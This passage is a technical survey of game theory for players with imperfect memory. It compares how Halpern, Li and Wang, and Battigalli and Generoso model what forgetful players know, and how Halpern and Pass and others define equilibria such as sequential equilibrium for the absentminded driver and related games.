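If her information set at the bet reflects only what she can see at that moment, it contains two nodes, and every uniform strategy wins half the time. A player who remembers the card always wins, because she is certain at one node that he has the king and at the other that he has the 3. Equilibrium theory assigns only one set of probabilities to each information set, so the nodes have to go into separate sets to represent both beliefs. Player 2 in the hidden-move game, by contrast, would have the same belief at either of her nodes.

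The main fault is in how the modeller drew the information set. The opponent played his card face up, so the game gave the player that information, and a tree for a player with perfect recall should include everything she has learned so far. Battigalli and Generoso distinguish the flow of messages a player receives from the stock of information she retains. In a friendly game of chess where nobody writes down the moves, the players have to remember them, but in a tournament or on an online platform they have a log. The card player can likewise tell the nodes apart if she has a good memory or a list of the cards played.

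However, the formal definition of perfect recall doesn't always rule out this error, because it compares only the player's own information sets and actions. In the small card game, the player leads before the opponent plays and doesn't move again until she bets. Her list of information sets and actions is therefore the same at both betting nodes: her first set, the card she led and the set at the bet. The badly drawn tree satisfies perfect recall, although the player would have to forget a card she saw to fit it. If she had moved between seeing the card and betting, the lists would have differed and the tree would not have satisfied the definition.

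*Conditional Recall* (2025) cites Ritzberger's result that perfect recall combines three properties: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have unambiguous meanings. In the usual tree, players have information sets only when it is their turn, so "what they knew" can only mean what they knew at those times.

Battigalli and Generoso show why it matters what a player learns between turns. In their example, Dave, a committee member, may get the move directly from the chair or after two colleagues have voted. He receives the same message either way, so his two nodes form one information set. But suppose that when the colleagues vote, he also gets an earlier message saying only that the chair has moved. He has nothing to decide at that point, but he can later tell the two cases apart by counting his messages. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999),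 in *Synchronic Information, Knowledge and Common Knowledge in Extensive Games*, specify each player's information at every node, including those where someone else moves.

### Returning to the same position

In the last example, the game can go on forever because play can return to an earlier position. Li and Wang accept that player 2 cannot tell two positions apart on her first visit. They say that whether she is just as uncertain when her own action brings her back depends on the player, not on the rules.

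Suppose a machine is in state A or state B, and player 2 doesn't know which. She can press a button or walk away. In state B, pressing the button ends the game. In state A, the button does nothing, and she faces the same two options again. If the game continues after she presses the button, she can infer that the machine is in state A, but only if she remembers pressing it.

A diagram of this game can include a loop from A back to A. Computer scientists often draw games this way to represent endless play in a finite diagram. A game tree has no loops, so each return is a new node, just as a chess position that occurs twice appears at two nodes. Whoever draws the tree must decide whether the node after the first press belongs in the same information set as the two starting nodes. If it does, the player is absentminded. Perfect recall rules this out, so the new node needs its own information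 set.

The example is therefore consistent with the theory of game trees with perfect recall, but it challenges the claim that information sets come from the rules alone. The machine, the button and the payoffs are the same whether or not the player remembers pressing the button, but the tree is different. A defender of the structural reading could put a counter on the machine, so that the game itself would supply the number of presses. Without a counter, the modeller has to decide how good the player's memory is before drawing the tree.

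## Deriving what players know from the rules and their abilities

An information set combines the information a player receives from the game with what she notices, remembers or works out for herself. Three formal models describe these separately. Halpern gives each player a record of what she has in mind. Li and Wang calculate her knowledge move by move from the rules and her powers of observation. Battigalli and Generoso start with the messages she receives from the game and add a description of her memory.

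### Runs and local states

Halpern's model comes from computer science, where it describes networks of machines that exchange messages. At every moment each player has a **local state**, which contains all the information she has. In poker it might include her own cards, other cards she has seen, the bets she remembers and her beliefs about the other players' strategies. A forgetful player's local state leaves out what she has forgotten. Everything else that matters is part of the state of the "environment", which in a game can be the node that play has reached.

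A global state consists of the environment's state and every player's local state at one moment. A **run** is a sequence of global states that describes one complete play of the game, and a **system** is a set of runs.

The modeller can recover information sets from this description, even though it doesn't contain them. A player can't distinguish two moments if she has the same local state at both, whether the moments are in the same run or different runs. She knows a fact if it holds at every moment she can't distinguish from the present one. Her strategy assigns an action to each local state, so she takes the same action wherever she has the same information.

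In the match-nature game, the player sees chance move to x1 or x2 and is supposed to forget this if she continues to {x3, x4}. Suppose her local state there contains only "choose L or R", and the system has one run for each of the tree's six end points. Then she has the same local state at x3 and x4, and the information set in the tree is correct. If her local state also includes her current plan, and she switches plans at x1, her local states at x3 and x4 differ. The two nodes are then in different information sets, and playing L at one and R at the other is an ordinary strategy.

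Her knowledge also depends on which runs the modeller includes in the system. Suppose her local state is again "choose L or R", but the system contains only the runs in which she follows the R plan. Only one of these two runs, the one through x2, brings her to that local state, so by the definition she knows that she is at x4. Her local state doesn't mention her plan, but leaving out all the other runs has the same effect as telling her what it is. The modeller can use the same method to represent a player who infers a hidden move from her opponent's preferences.

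The framework therefore allows many descriptions of the same tree, and the modeller must choose one. Halpern sees this requirement as the framework's advantage.

### Programs with tests for knowledge

Halpern and Moses use these systems to define equilibrium through **knowledge-based programs**, which are instructions that depend on what a player knows or believes, such as "if you don't believe that Ann received the information, send her a message". The instruction doesn't specify how the player would find out whether Ann received it, so players with good and bad memories can follow the same program.

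Their program for games in which each player simply picks a strategy amounts to the rule that a player should use strategy S if they believe that they are about to use S and that no other strategy would give them a higher expected payoff. The second condition is counterfactual because the player imagines using a different strategy while everyone else keeps to theirs.

A player can't run this program directly, because what she should believe depends on what everyone does, and what they do depends on the program. Halpern and Moses avoid this circularity by starting with a candidate set of ordinary strategies. They generate the runs that these strategies produce and evaluate the program's conditions in that system. The strategies implement the program if both prescribe the same actions in every run with positive probability. Some programs have no implementation and some have several, just as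 a game may have no equilibrium of a given kind or more than one.

A small game in the paper shows how the familiar types of equilibrium emerge. Player 1 chooses up or down at the same time as player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Down | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player starts in a local state labeled with a strategy, and the candidate is for each to play that strategy. Suppose both players believe beforehand that the pair of states is up-left, up-right or down-left, with probability 1/3 each. If player 1's state is up, he thinks left and right are equally likely. Up is then worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and down is worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so he gains nothing by switching. If his state is down, he is sure that player 2 will play left, and down gives him 4 instead of 3. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the program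 prescribes that both players follow their states.

This is a **correlated equilibrium**. The players could achieve it with a mediator who draws one of the three pairs and tells each player only their own part. Each player gets 8/3 on average.

For a Nash equilibrium, the two strategies must also be independent under the shared probabilities, so that a player learns nothing about the other's state from their own. In one such equilibrium, each player chooses each of the two actions with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 2.

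If the players may have different prior beliefs, the program yields **rationalizable** strategies, which are best replies to some belief about opponents who also choose best replies to some belief. Player 1 may play down because he is sure player 2 will play left, while player 2 plays right because she is sure player 1 will play up. Both get 0, but neither belief is absurd, since left is player 2's best reply to down and up is player 1's best reply to right.

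Halpern and Moses have a second program for game trees, in which players choose one move at a time. It characterizes sequential equilibrium, which requires good choices even at information sets that the strategies never reach. They give every initial state a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any ordinary positive number. Every information set then has a positive probability, so Bayes' rule always applies. They ignore infinitesimal differences when comparing expected payoffs. Counting those differences gives a stricter concept, Selten's "trembling hand" perfect equilibrium.

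A modeller can use the programs even where information sets misdescribe what players know, but the theorem about sequential equilibrium doesn't apply there. It covers only games with perfect recall and assumes that a local state consists of the player's initial state and her current information set. The theorems about all four concepts also assume that no player changes strategy during play.

In the match-nature game, which lacks perfect recall, the R plan and the L plan both implement the move-by-move program if the player cannot switch plans, although the L plan is worth less. The same two plans pass Battigalli's constrained test. In both cases, the reason is that the player expects to keep to her plan at {x3, x4} whatever she does at x1 or x2.

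### Calculating what a player knows

Li and Wang complain that systems of this kind describe play as a whole, without separating the rules from assumptions about the players. They want to calculate what players know from more basic ingredients. Their model has five ingredients. The first two belong to the rules and the other three to the players.

- The **game arena** specifies the states of the game, who moves at each, the available actions and where each action leads. It may contain loops.
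- The **game information** lists the facts that the game supplies to each player at each state. A player whose turn it is always learns which actions she has.
- The **initial uncertainty** describes what each player doesn't know about the starting state, such as the other players' cards.
- The **observation model** specifies which actions each player can tell apart when somebody takes them.
- The **update mechanism** determines how players combine new information with what they already know.

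Their update rule has three conditions. After a move, a player can't distinguish two positions if and only if

1. she couldn't distinguish the positions before the move,
2. the actions that led to the new positions look the same to her, and
3. the game supplies her with the same information at both new positions.

Let w and u be positions, a and b actions, and O(wa) the information a player receives after action a at w. We write w ~ u if she can't tell the two positions apart, and a ≈ b if she can't tell the two actions apart. Then wa ~ ub exactly when w ~ u, a ≈ b and O(wa) = O(ub). The modeller starts with the initial uncertainty and applies this rule after every move to produce a tree of possible runs and its information sets.

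In the tree where player 1 writes a or b and hands the paper to a referee, there is only one starting position, so the first condition holds. The referee makes the same announcement after either letter, so the third condition holds too, and whether player 2 can distinguish the two positions depends on the second. She can if the letter shows through the paper, but not if she can't see what player 1 is writing. Her information set during play has one node if she can see the letter and two if she can't, although the game information is the same in both cases. If the referee instead reads the letter aloud, the third condition fails and she can tell the positions apart even if she can't see the writing.

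The calculation continues after her own move. Suppose she didn't see the letter and played c. She still can't tell "a, then c" from "b, then c" unless the game gives her new information. If the referee now pays her, she gets 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so she learns what player 1 wrote. Li and Wang don't even require that players can tell their own actions apart, because some games may make people act blindfolded.

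In the match-nature game, the player sees chance's move, so she can distinguish x1 from x2. If she continues, she takes the same action from either node and receives the same information from the game at x3 and x4. But the first condition fails because she could already distinguish x1 from x2, so she can also distinguish x3 from x4 and match chance's move.

Halpern's player forgets chance's move and reconstructs it from her change of plan. Under this update rule, players never forget anything, because once a player can distinguish two positions, she can distinguish everything that follows from one of them from everything that follows from the other. The calculation shows that the information set {x3, x4} is wrong for a player with a perfect memory, but it doesn't help with the forgetful player that Piccione and Rubinstein had in mind.

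Players in the model also always know how many moves have taken place, because the rule compares only positions the same number of moves from the start. The model can't represent the absentminded driver, because at the second exit he would know that he had already passed the first. It also can't represent some players with perfect memories, such as Dave, the committee member who isn't told whether his colleagues voted before his turn. In Li and Wang's model, he could tell the two cases apart because they involve different numbers of moves.

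### When the rules and the run agree

Li and Wang prove two theorems about when confusing a game's rules with a run of the game is harmless. The first covers perfect information, which they define strictly as every player having different information at every state, including states where someone else moves. The proof matches each position in a run with the state of the arena that play has reached. The same actions are available at the position and at its matching state, and they lead to matching results. A player can never confuse positions that belong to different states, because her information differs between those states. The observation model therefore makes no difference.

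The match covers only statements about what players know now and what would be true after further moves, because the paper's logical language can't express anything else, such as statements about the past. When two orders of moves produce the same chess position, they lead to one state in the arena but two positions in the run. A player may remember which order occurred, but her memory doesn't affect whether any statement in the language is true.

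The second theorem allows imperfect information but assumes that everyone knows the starting state. Li and Wang compare the run with a tree in which a player can't distinguish two positions if the game has given her the same information at every step on the way to them. The run and the tree have the same structure if and only if observation is "non-informative", meaning that whenever a player sees a difference between two actions that could help her tell positions apart, the game gives her different information afterwards anyway. Reading a letter through thin paper violates this condition unless the referee is about to read the letter aloud, because then the player learns nothing extra from the peek.

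This second theorem supports ordinary information sets less than it may seem. The tree used in the comparison already includes everything the game has supplied so far, so the comparison assumes that players remember it. Suppose that in the match-nature game an announcer names chance's move at x1 and x2. Watching chance move then adds no information and the theorem applies, but its tree has x3 and x4 in separate information sets because the announcements differed. The run matches the information the game has supplied up to that point, while the set {x3, x4} shows only what the game supplies at the last step.

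### Knowledge that would count as a miracle

Li and Wang also give a complete list of axioms for their logic, from which one can prove every statement that holds in all their models. One axiom expresses perfect recall: if a player knows before an action that something will be true after it, she still knows it afterwards. Another, called "no miracles", allows a player to learn only from the appearance of an action and from the information the game then supplies.

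The model handles two of the three examples used to argue that perfect memory is not enough to make the readings agree. The card player can tell the positions apart because her opponent's two cards look different when he plays them. The player who presses the machine's button can tell the positions apart because the game provides different information when it ends and when it continues.

In the third example, a player knows that her opponent is rational and works out his hidden move. She learns where she is even though a and b look the same to her and the referee makes the same announcement after either, which the "no miracles" axiom forbids. The update rule doesn't include payoffs or preferences, so it puts both nodes in her information set however foolish it would be to choose b. Li and Wang suggest that a later version could include the strategies players expect from one another, much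 as Halpern's local states do.

The model also cannot represent secret peeking. The observation relations are the same in every run, so if player 2 can read through the paper, player 1 knows that she can. Describing a player who is unsure whether his opponent saw him would require representing uncertainty about observation, which Li and Wang list as another possible extension.

GDL-II, a language for describing games with imperfect information to general game-playing programs, has a similar update rule. A player can't distinguish two histories if she has received the same information and taken the same actions in both. But GDL-II treats what a player can observe as information supplied by the game, and it represents initial uncertainty with random moves from a known start, so it has no separate way to represent facts about the player.

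### Messages and memory

Battigalli and Generoso start from their "separation principle" that a description of the rules should not depend on who plays. Economists already treat attitudes to risk this way, describing the monetary prizes first and adding each person's taste for gambling later. On their view, a separate theory should likewise describe players' memory.

In their model, a feedback function determines who receives a message after each sequence of actions and what the message contains. Every message includes the actions available to its recipient. A player who receives a message is "alert", and she is "active" if she also has at least two actions to choose from. The **flow** of information is her personal history, the ordered list of messages she has received and actions she has taken. If two sequences of play produce the same personal history for her, the rules give her no way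 to tell them apart.

An information set describes the **stock** of information a player has at one moment, which Battigalli and Generoso compare to a snapshot. To get from the flow of information to this stock, they add a **memory correspondence** M. For each personal history h, M(h) is the set of histories that she can't rule out afterwards. If her memory is perfect, M(h) contains only h. If the actual play p gave her history h, she considers another play q possible if q would have given her a history in M(h). They require only that she remembers the latest message, since otherwise she might not know what she can do.

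In the paper's version of the absentminded driver problem, the driver receives the message "You are at a crossing" at both exits. His personal history at the first exit contains only that message. At the second, it contains the message, then "continue", then the message again. The histories differ, so the rules give him enough information to tell the exits apart, and any confusion must come from his memory. The paper describes several kinds of imperfect memory, most of which would not confuse him.

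| What the driver retains | Can he tell the exits apart? |
|---|---|
| The whole history | Yes |
| The latest message and the number of items so far | Yes, because the history has one item at the first exit and three at the second |
| How often each item occurred, but not the order | Yes, because the message has occurred once or twice |
| Which items occurred, but not how often or in what order | Yes, because "continue" occurs only in the second history |
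| The latest message and nothing else | No |

The driver is absentminded only if he both loses count and forgets that he ever chose to continue. Battigalli and Generoso treat this as an extreme but natural failure of memory.

An ordinary game tree has perfect recall if and only if some flow of messages produces it for players with perfect memories. Perfect recall also results when feedback is **cumulative**, meaning that each message repeats everything the player was told and did before. In a series of sealed-bid auctions, for example, bidders must remember earlier rounds themselves if the auctioneer announces only the latest winning bid. If the auctioneer republishes every bid from every earlier round, a forgetful bidder has the same information as an attentive one.

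The third result is that every pattern of information sets, including those with imperfect recall or absentmindedness, arises from some combination of messages and memory. In one such combination, each message contains the name of the player's current information set, and she remembers only the latest message. She then confuses two nodes exactly when they are in the same set. The model can therefore express everything an ordinary tree can, but because this construction always works, we can infer little from a tree about the messages and memory that produced it.

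The match-nature game needs only one set of rules in this model. The player receives a message naming chance's move at x1 and x2, and the message "choose L or R" at x3 and x4. A player with a perfect memory can tell x3 from x4, but one who retains only the latest message can't. Li and Wang's model describes only the player with a perfect memory.

This kind of memory leaves out the player's own plan, because personal histories contain only messages and actions. They can't represent a player who forgets chance's move but remembers changing her mind, unless the modeller makes "change plan" one of the actions. Similarly, if Alice tosses a coin at breakfast to choose a plan for locking and checking the door, her history later includes whether she locked it but not which plan she was following.

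### Confusion without information sets

Some failures of memory don't produce information sets. A driver on a long highway might confuse the 16th exit with the 17th, and the 17th with the 18th, but never the 16th with the 18th. At the 17th exit he considers all three possible, but at the 16th he rules out the 18th. The sets of exits he considers possible overlap, so they aren't information sets, which divide a player's nodes into separate groups. Battigalli and Generoso can describe him with "approximate memory", in which a player can't rule out histories sufficiently similar to the real one.

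They can also describe false memories. Suppose Alice leaves the door unlocked and later feels certain that she locked it. The histories she considers possible then don't include the real one. An ordinary information set always contains the node that play has reached, so it can represent doubt about the door but not Alice's mistake. Li and Wang's update rule has the same limit, as does Halpern's definition of knowledge, under which a player always considers the actual moment possible.

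It is less clear what such players should do. The usual argument for uniformity is that a player can't act differently at nodes she can't tell apart. By this argument, the driver on the long highway must act the same way at the 16th and 17th exits, and at the 17th and 18th. He must then act the same way at the 16th and 18th, although he can tell those two apart. Battigalli and Generoso don't face this problem because they don't analyse strategies. Their game structures leave out payoffs, and they leave strategic reasoning by forgetful players to future work. Their account of the absentminded driver explains how he confuses the exits, but it doesn't determine whether he should continue with probability 2/3 or 4/9.

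### What each model can express

The three models differ in which departures from the rules they allow.

| Situation | Local states | Update rule | Messages and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| She forgets what the game told her | Yes | No | Yes |
| She loses count of the moves | Yes | No | Yes |
| She sees more than the rules supply | Yes | Yes | Only as an extra message in the rules |
| She remembers her current plan | Yes | No | Only if changing plans is an action |
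| She infers a move from her opponent's preferences | Yes | No | No |
| She confuses neighbouring positions but not distant ones | No | No | Yes |

Under Li and Wang's update rule, a player can know more than the game reveals to her, but not less. In Battigalli and Generoso's model, her memory correspondence can lose or distort information she received, but it can't distinguish two sequences of play that gave her the same history. If she reads a letter through thin paper, their model therefore has to represent what she learns as a message, even though the game's rules don't provide it. Li and Wang suggest adding forgetful update mechanisms and explicit records of past information, which would bring the two approaches closer together.

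Local states can express more because the modeller writes them directly, but they don't explain how the player came to know what they contain. If a modeller puts chance's move into the local state at x3, the system doesn't show whether the player remembered the move, found a note about it or inferred it from her plan. In the other two models, the modeller must supply that explanation, and the model determines what follows from it.

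The modeller must still decide what belongs to the rules and what belongs to the player. Li and Wang acknowledge that this distinction is sometimes unclear. A card game may forbid players to look at one another's hands, so what they observe depends partly on the rules. The rules also require shuffling the deck, which may leave players uncertain at the start.

Battigalli and Generoso's only condition on memory raises a similar difficulty. They assume that a player always remembers and understands the latest message, and they admit that this may demand a lot of her when the message is complex. Under cumulative feedback, the message could be a record of 200 rounds of bidding. In the formal result, a bidder who receives this record counts as remembering every round, but she may not be able to take it in before she has to bid.

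## Equilibrium when players may or may not reconsider

Modeling what a forgetful player knows doesn't yet determine what she should do. For game trees with perfect recall, the usual guide is sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be best at every information set, including those that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, a policeman threatens to cause a crash if a driver flees instead of surrendering. If the driver believes the threat and surrenders, the policeman never has to carry it out. But each of them would lose 1 in a crash, and the policeman expects to lose less by letting the driver reach the highway and trying to catch him there. Once the driver has fled, crashing is not the policeman's best choice, so the threat cannot be part of a sequential equilibrium.

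This requirement has two interpretations. On the "ex ante" view, a player commits before play to a strategy that remains best wherever the game may go. On the "interim" view, she decides at each information set whether to keep her strategy. The two views give the same strategies when players have perfect recall, but not when they are forgetful. Halpern and Pass define an equilibrium for the committed player, then use it to analyse the player who may reconsider.

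The match-nature game shows why Halpern and Pass need a new definition. No strategy in the game is best at both x1 and x2, so it has no sequential equilibrium in the usual sense. Even the best plan, the R plan (stop at x1, continue at x2, then play R), fails at x1. Halpern and Pass see a second fault in the usual definition as perhaps more serious. At x1, it compares the R plan with switching to L at x3 while still playing R at x4. The rules forbid that combination, so the R plan is rejected for doing worse than something that isn't a strategy.

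### When one information set comes after another

Halpern and Pass define an order on information sets to specify which switches are legal. A set X′ comes after X if every node in X′ has a node of X before it on its path. In the match-nature game, {x3, x4} comes after neither {x1} nor {x2}, because the path to x3 runs through x1 and the path to x4 runs through x2.

Suppose a player has been using strategy b and considers changing to b′ at X. There are two ways to describe the change.

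- **(b, X, b′)** is a switch at nodes. She plays b until play reaches a node of X, and b′ from then on.
- **[b, X, b′]** is a switch at information sets. She plays b′ at X and at every information set that comes after X, and b everywhere else.

If b is the R plan, b′ is the L plan and the change happens at x1, the results are as follows.

| Change | At x1 | At x2 | At x3 | At x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
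| (b, {x1}, b′) | continue | continue | L | R |
| [b, {x1}, b′] | continue | continue | R | R |

The first row violates uniformity. The second is a legal strategy, but it gives her −6 after x1, where she could have had 2 by stopping. So she has no reason to make the change, and the R plan is best at x1 after all.

A switch [b, X, b′] always produces a strategy, because it assigns one behaviour to each information set. Halpern and Pass prove that a switch at nodes produces a strategy only when it gives the same result as [b, X, b′]. If the two differ, some information set has nodes that follow X, where the player would use b′, and nodes that don't, where the player would use b. With perfect recall this cannot happen, since a player who passed through X on the way to one node of a set passed through it on the way to all of them.

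The restriction makes sense for someone who commits herself before chance moves. Replacing R with L would raise her payoff after x1 from 2 to 3, provided she also continued there, but it would lower her payoff after x2 from 4 to −2. She has to count both effects. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that someone already at x1 has no such reason to care about x2, and they treat her case separately.

### Changing one set or several

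Their preliminary definition, sequential′ equilibrium, requires that no player can gain at any information set by a switch of the form [b, X, b′]. Both the R plan and the L plan meet this requirement. As in Battigalli's constrained test, the L plan passes because a player at x2 expects to play L if she continues, so she stops. In a one-player game, a Nash equilibrium is a best plan. The L plan is worth less than the R plan, so it is a sequential′ equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

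Even a strategy worth 2 can be an equilibrium. Suppose the player stops at both x1 and x2, and would toss a fair coin between L and R if she reached {x3, x4}. Continuing would be worth −1.5 from x1 and 1 from x2, so she is right to stop. Her beliefs at {x3, x4} depend on how likely she is to continue by mistake at each of x1 and x2. If those probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 3, L and R are both worth 0 at {x3, x4}, and she has no reason to replace the coin toss.

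To get from either of these strategies to the R plan, the player must change her behaviour at several information sets at once. Halpern and Pass's final definition of sequential equilibrium therefore allows changes at a collection of sets. A set comes after a collection if each of its nodes comes after a node in some member of the collection. {x1} and {x2} together precede {x3, x4}, though neither does alone, so the player may now revise her whole strategy, and only the R plan survives. Because one of the collections contains all of a player's information sets, every sequential equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

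Adding a node before chance's move, at which the player's only option is to proceed, also eliminates the L plan. All her other information sets come after this one, so she can revise her whole plan there even under the preliminary definition. Halpern and Pass prove that if each player has an initial information set of this kind, every sequential′ equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. With perfect recall, adding a move with only one option would change nothing. Here the move represents an opportunity to plan, which players have under the preliminary definition only if their tree includes such a move, but which every player has under the final definition.

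With perfect recall, a strategy is best at every information set if the player cannot gain by changing her action at any single set while keeping the rest of her strategy. This check is not sufficient in the enlarged match-nature game. The L plan passes it at every set, but the player would gain by replacing the whole plan at the start.

### Randomizing before play and during it

So far the player has not needed to randomize, but in games with several players she may have to, and if she is forgetful, it matters when she makes her random draws. Hillas and Kvasov (2020), in *Backward induction in games without perfect recall*, discuss a variant of a game that Kuhn devised. A coin toss selects one of two players, who can quit and pay the other 1, or play on. If that player plays on, player 1 chooses S or D. Under S, the other player pays the selected player 2, and D reverses the payment. Player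 1 chooses without remembering whether she was selected. She could also be a pair of partners who cannot talk to each other.

Player 1 wants to coordinate her two decisions. If she plans to choose S, she should play on when selected, and if she plans to choose D, she should quit. In the only equilibrium in mixed strategies, she draws the plan "play on, then S" with probability 1/4 and "quit, then D" with probability 3/4. Player 2, when selected, plays on with probability 3/4. Player 1 wins 3/8 per game on average. A behavioural strategy can't link her two decisions, just as it couldn't link Alice's locking and checking. The game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

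The absentminded driver, by contrast, needs to randomize during play. A lottery between his two pure plans gives him an expected payoff of at most 1, but a fresh draw at each exit gives him up to 4/3. A **behavioural strategy mixture** lets a player randomize both before play, by drawing a behavioural strategy, and during play, by following it. Halpern and Pass use these mixtures throughout because Isbell found a game with no Nash equilibrium in either mixed or behavioural strategies.

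A player has infinitely many behavioural strategies, but Hillas and Kvasov show that she never needs to mix over more of them than the number of end points in the tree plus one. No single finite set of strategies is enough for every purpose, however. For any finite set the driver has, some value of p between 0 and 1 produces a probability distribution over destinations that no lottery over the set can match.

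Halpern and Pass assume that a player remembers which behavioural strategy she drew, and this affects her beliefs. In Kuhn's game, if player 1 drew "play on, then S" and now has to choose between S and D, she thinks there is a 4/7 probability that she was selected. If she drew "quit, then D", she is certain that player 2 was selected, because she would have quit if she had been selected. The information set is the same in both cases, so Halpern and Pass give her a separate set of beliefs for each strategy she might have drawn.

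A player also has to consider which strategies the other players drew. Suppose an opponent draws one of two strategies. The first, drawn with probability 2/3, has him go left nine times in ten. The second, drawn with probability 1/3, has him go left one time in ten. If he goes left, the odds are 18 to 1 that he drew the first strategy. If he goes right, they are 9 to 2 that he drew the second. Even if the player cannot see his move, she has to attach these different odds to her two nodes, because his strategy may also determine what he does later. Halpern and Pass include these odds in their definition of beliefs.

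### Which equilibria exist

Halpern and Pass use perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, to prove that their equilibria exist. Selten supposed that players' hands may tremble, so every action has at least some small probability. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of the games with trembles as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium in behavioural strategy mixtures, even if the players are forgetful.

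Every perfect equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium. Trembles ensure that play reaches every information set with positive probability. If a player could gain at X by changing to [b, X, b′], the change would affect only what follows X, so it would also raise her payoff in the whole game, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for a collection of information sets. Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium, so it also has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In games with perfect recall, this definition of sequential equilibrium agrees with that of Kreps and Wilson.

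Absentmindedness makes it less clear what counts as a tremble. Hillas and Kvasov imagine a driver who gets 1 for reaching home and 0 otherwise. His best plan is to continue with probability 1/2, which gets him home a quarter of the time. A second person bets on the result without seeing the trip. She gets 3 if she correctly bets that he reached home, and 1 if she correctly bets that he did not. If a tremble only means that each action has some minimum probability, the driver can still continue with probability exactly 1/2, and both bets are worth 3/4. If trembles also affect which behavioural strategy he draws, he gets home less than a quarter of the time, and betting that he did not get home is strictly better. Halpern and Pass use the first kind of tremble.

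### When chance allows second thoughts

The committed player never changes her plan. To model a player who may, Halpern and Pass turn the original tree into a **reconsideration game**. At every decision node, a chance move lets the player reconsider with a small probability ε, and otherwise she acts as she normally would. She can reconsider only once, and she remembers her new plan, so the nodes after she reconsiders belong to different information sets from those where she has not.

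The driver now has two information sets. One contains the two exits when he has not reconsidered. The other contains the first exit if he reconsiders there, the second exit if he reconsiders there, and the second exit if he has already reconsidered at the first. Let p be his probability of continuing at the first set and r his probability of continuing at the second. His expected payoff is

ε(4r − 3r²) + (1 − ε)p[ε(4 − 3r) + (1 − ε)(4 − 3p)].

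The first term covers trips on which he reconsiders at the first exit and uses r from then on. On the other trips he reaches the second exit with probability p, and he may reconsider there. A planner who chooses both p and r before the trip gets the following results.

| Chance of reconsidering, ε | Leaves if he hasn't reconsidered | Leaves if he has | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
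| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.51 |
| 1 | Never happens | 1/3 | 4/3 |

As ε approaches 0, the driver leaves with probability 1/3 ordinarily and 2/3 after reconsidering. These two answers seemed to conflict in the original problem, but here they apply at different information sets, and a single plan made at the bar contains both.

The driver's beliefs also become less controversial. When ε is small, he gets an offer to reconsider at the first exit with probability ε and at the second with probability close to (2/3)ε. If he gets an offer, the probability that he is at the first exit is 3/5. This is ordinary conditional probability, because he can get the offer only once per trip. Given these beliefs, leaving with probability 2/3 is worth 9/5, while staying with the original plan is worth 8/5. He reconsiders on about 5ε/3 of his trips and gains 1/5 each time, so his average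 payoff rises by about ε/3. In the original problem, a driver who acted on the same comparison at every exit lowered his average to 1.

In the match-nature game, the player may get to reconsider at x1 or x2. If she does so at x1, she continues and plays L, and if she does so at x2, she continues and plays R. Because she remembers her plan, the nodes that follow are in separate information sets, so she can play a different action at each. If she does not reconsider, she follows the R plan, and {x3, x4} remains a single set. Ignoring reconsideration at {x3, x4}, which makes no difference, her expected payoff is 3(1 − ε) + 3.5ε. When she reconsiders, she can get the 3.5 that no strategy in the original tree could achieve.

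Halpern and Pass also ask if a player could follow the same strategy whether or not she has reconsidered. They define an interim equilibrium on this basis, as a limit when ε goes to 0, and neither game has one. The driver's time-consistent plan, to continue with probability 4/9, would survive a reconsideration, but it doesn't qualify because a driver planning at the bar would choose 2/3.

The same method can represent a driver who changes only his present action and then forgets that he did. The second exit after a reconsideration then goes back into the ordinary information set. If he ordinarily continues with probability 2/3 and ε is close to 0, leaving and continuing have almost the same expected payoff when he reconsiders. Aumann and his colleagues defended the original plan in this way. Choosing between their answer and Piccione and Rubinstein's therefore means choosing which nodes to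 group together.

### Selves that cannot coordinate

Lambert and colleagues make this limited control the basis of their equilibria. A player's "selves" act at different visits, and each takes the behaviour of the others as given. In their game with the policeman and the camera, the driver gets 1 for escaping, and the policeman then loses 1. If the driver continues with probability p, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q and on the highway otherwise, the driver escapes with probability

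p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any q, this expression is largest at p = 0 or p = 1, so the driver never wants to randomize during the trip. But if he always leaves or always continues, the policeman can catch him every time, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

If each self controls only one visit, the game has an equilibrium with p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45. The driver believes he is at the first exit with probability 0.62, and leaving and continuing are each worth about 0.34 to him. The policeman is indifferent too, because the driver is equally likely to leave at the first exit and to pass both. The driver escapes on 38% of trips.

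A driver who could change his whole plan would do better by always leaving at the first exit, since the policeman waits there only 45% of the time and the driver would escape the other 55%. The selves don't make this change because each one reconsiders alone. There is also a different equilibrium if the driver can choose a plan at random before the trip and keep to it. He tosses a fair coin between always leaving and always continuing, the policeman tosses a coin between his two positions, and the driver escapes half the time. This is a sequential equilibrium in Halpern and Pass's sense.

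The inability to coordinate also lowers player 1's average payoff in Kuhn's game. If her selves act independently, one deciding whether to play on and the other choosing S or D, every equilibrium gives her an average of 0, compared with 3/8 when she can draw a joint plan. An average of 0 is a sensible prediction for partners who cannot agree on anything beforehand, but a single person could presumably think through both decisions before the game.

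Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium without lotteries over behavioural strategies. They treat each visit to an information set as a decision by a separate agent, and chance secretly assigns the agents to visits, much as in Gilboa's version of the driver problem. They then keep only the equilibria in which agents from the same information set behave alike. Their proof depends on frequency beliefs, such as the driver's 3/5, and they leave open whether the result holds for other beliefs.

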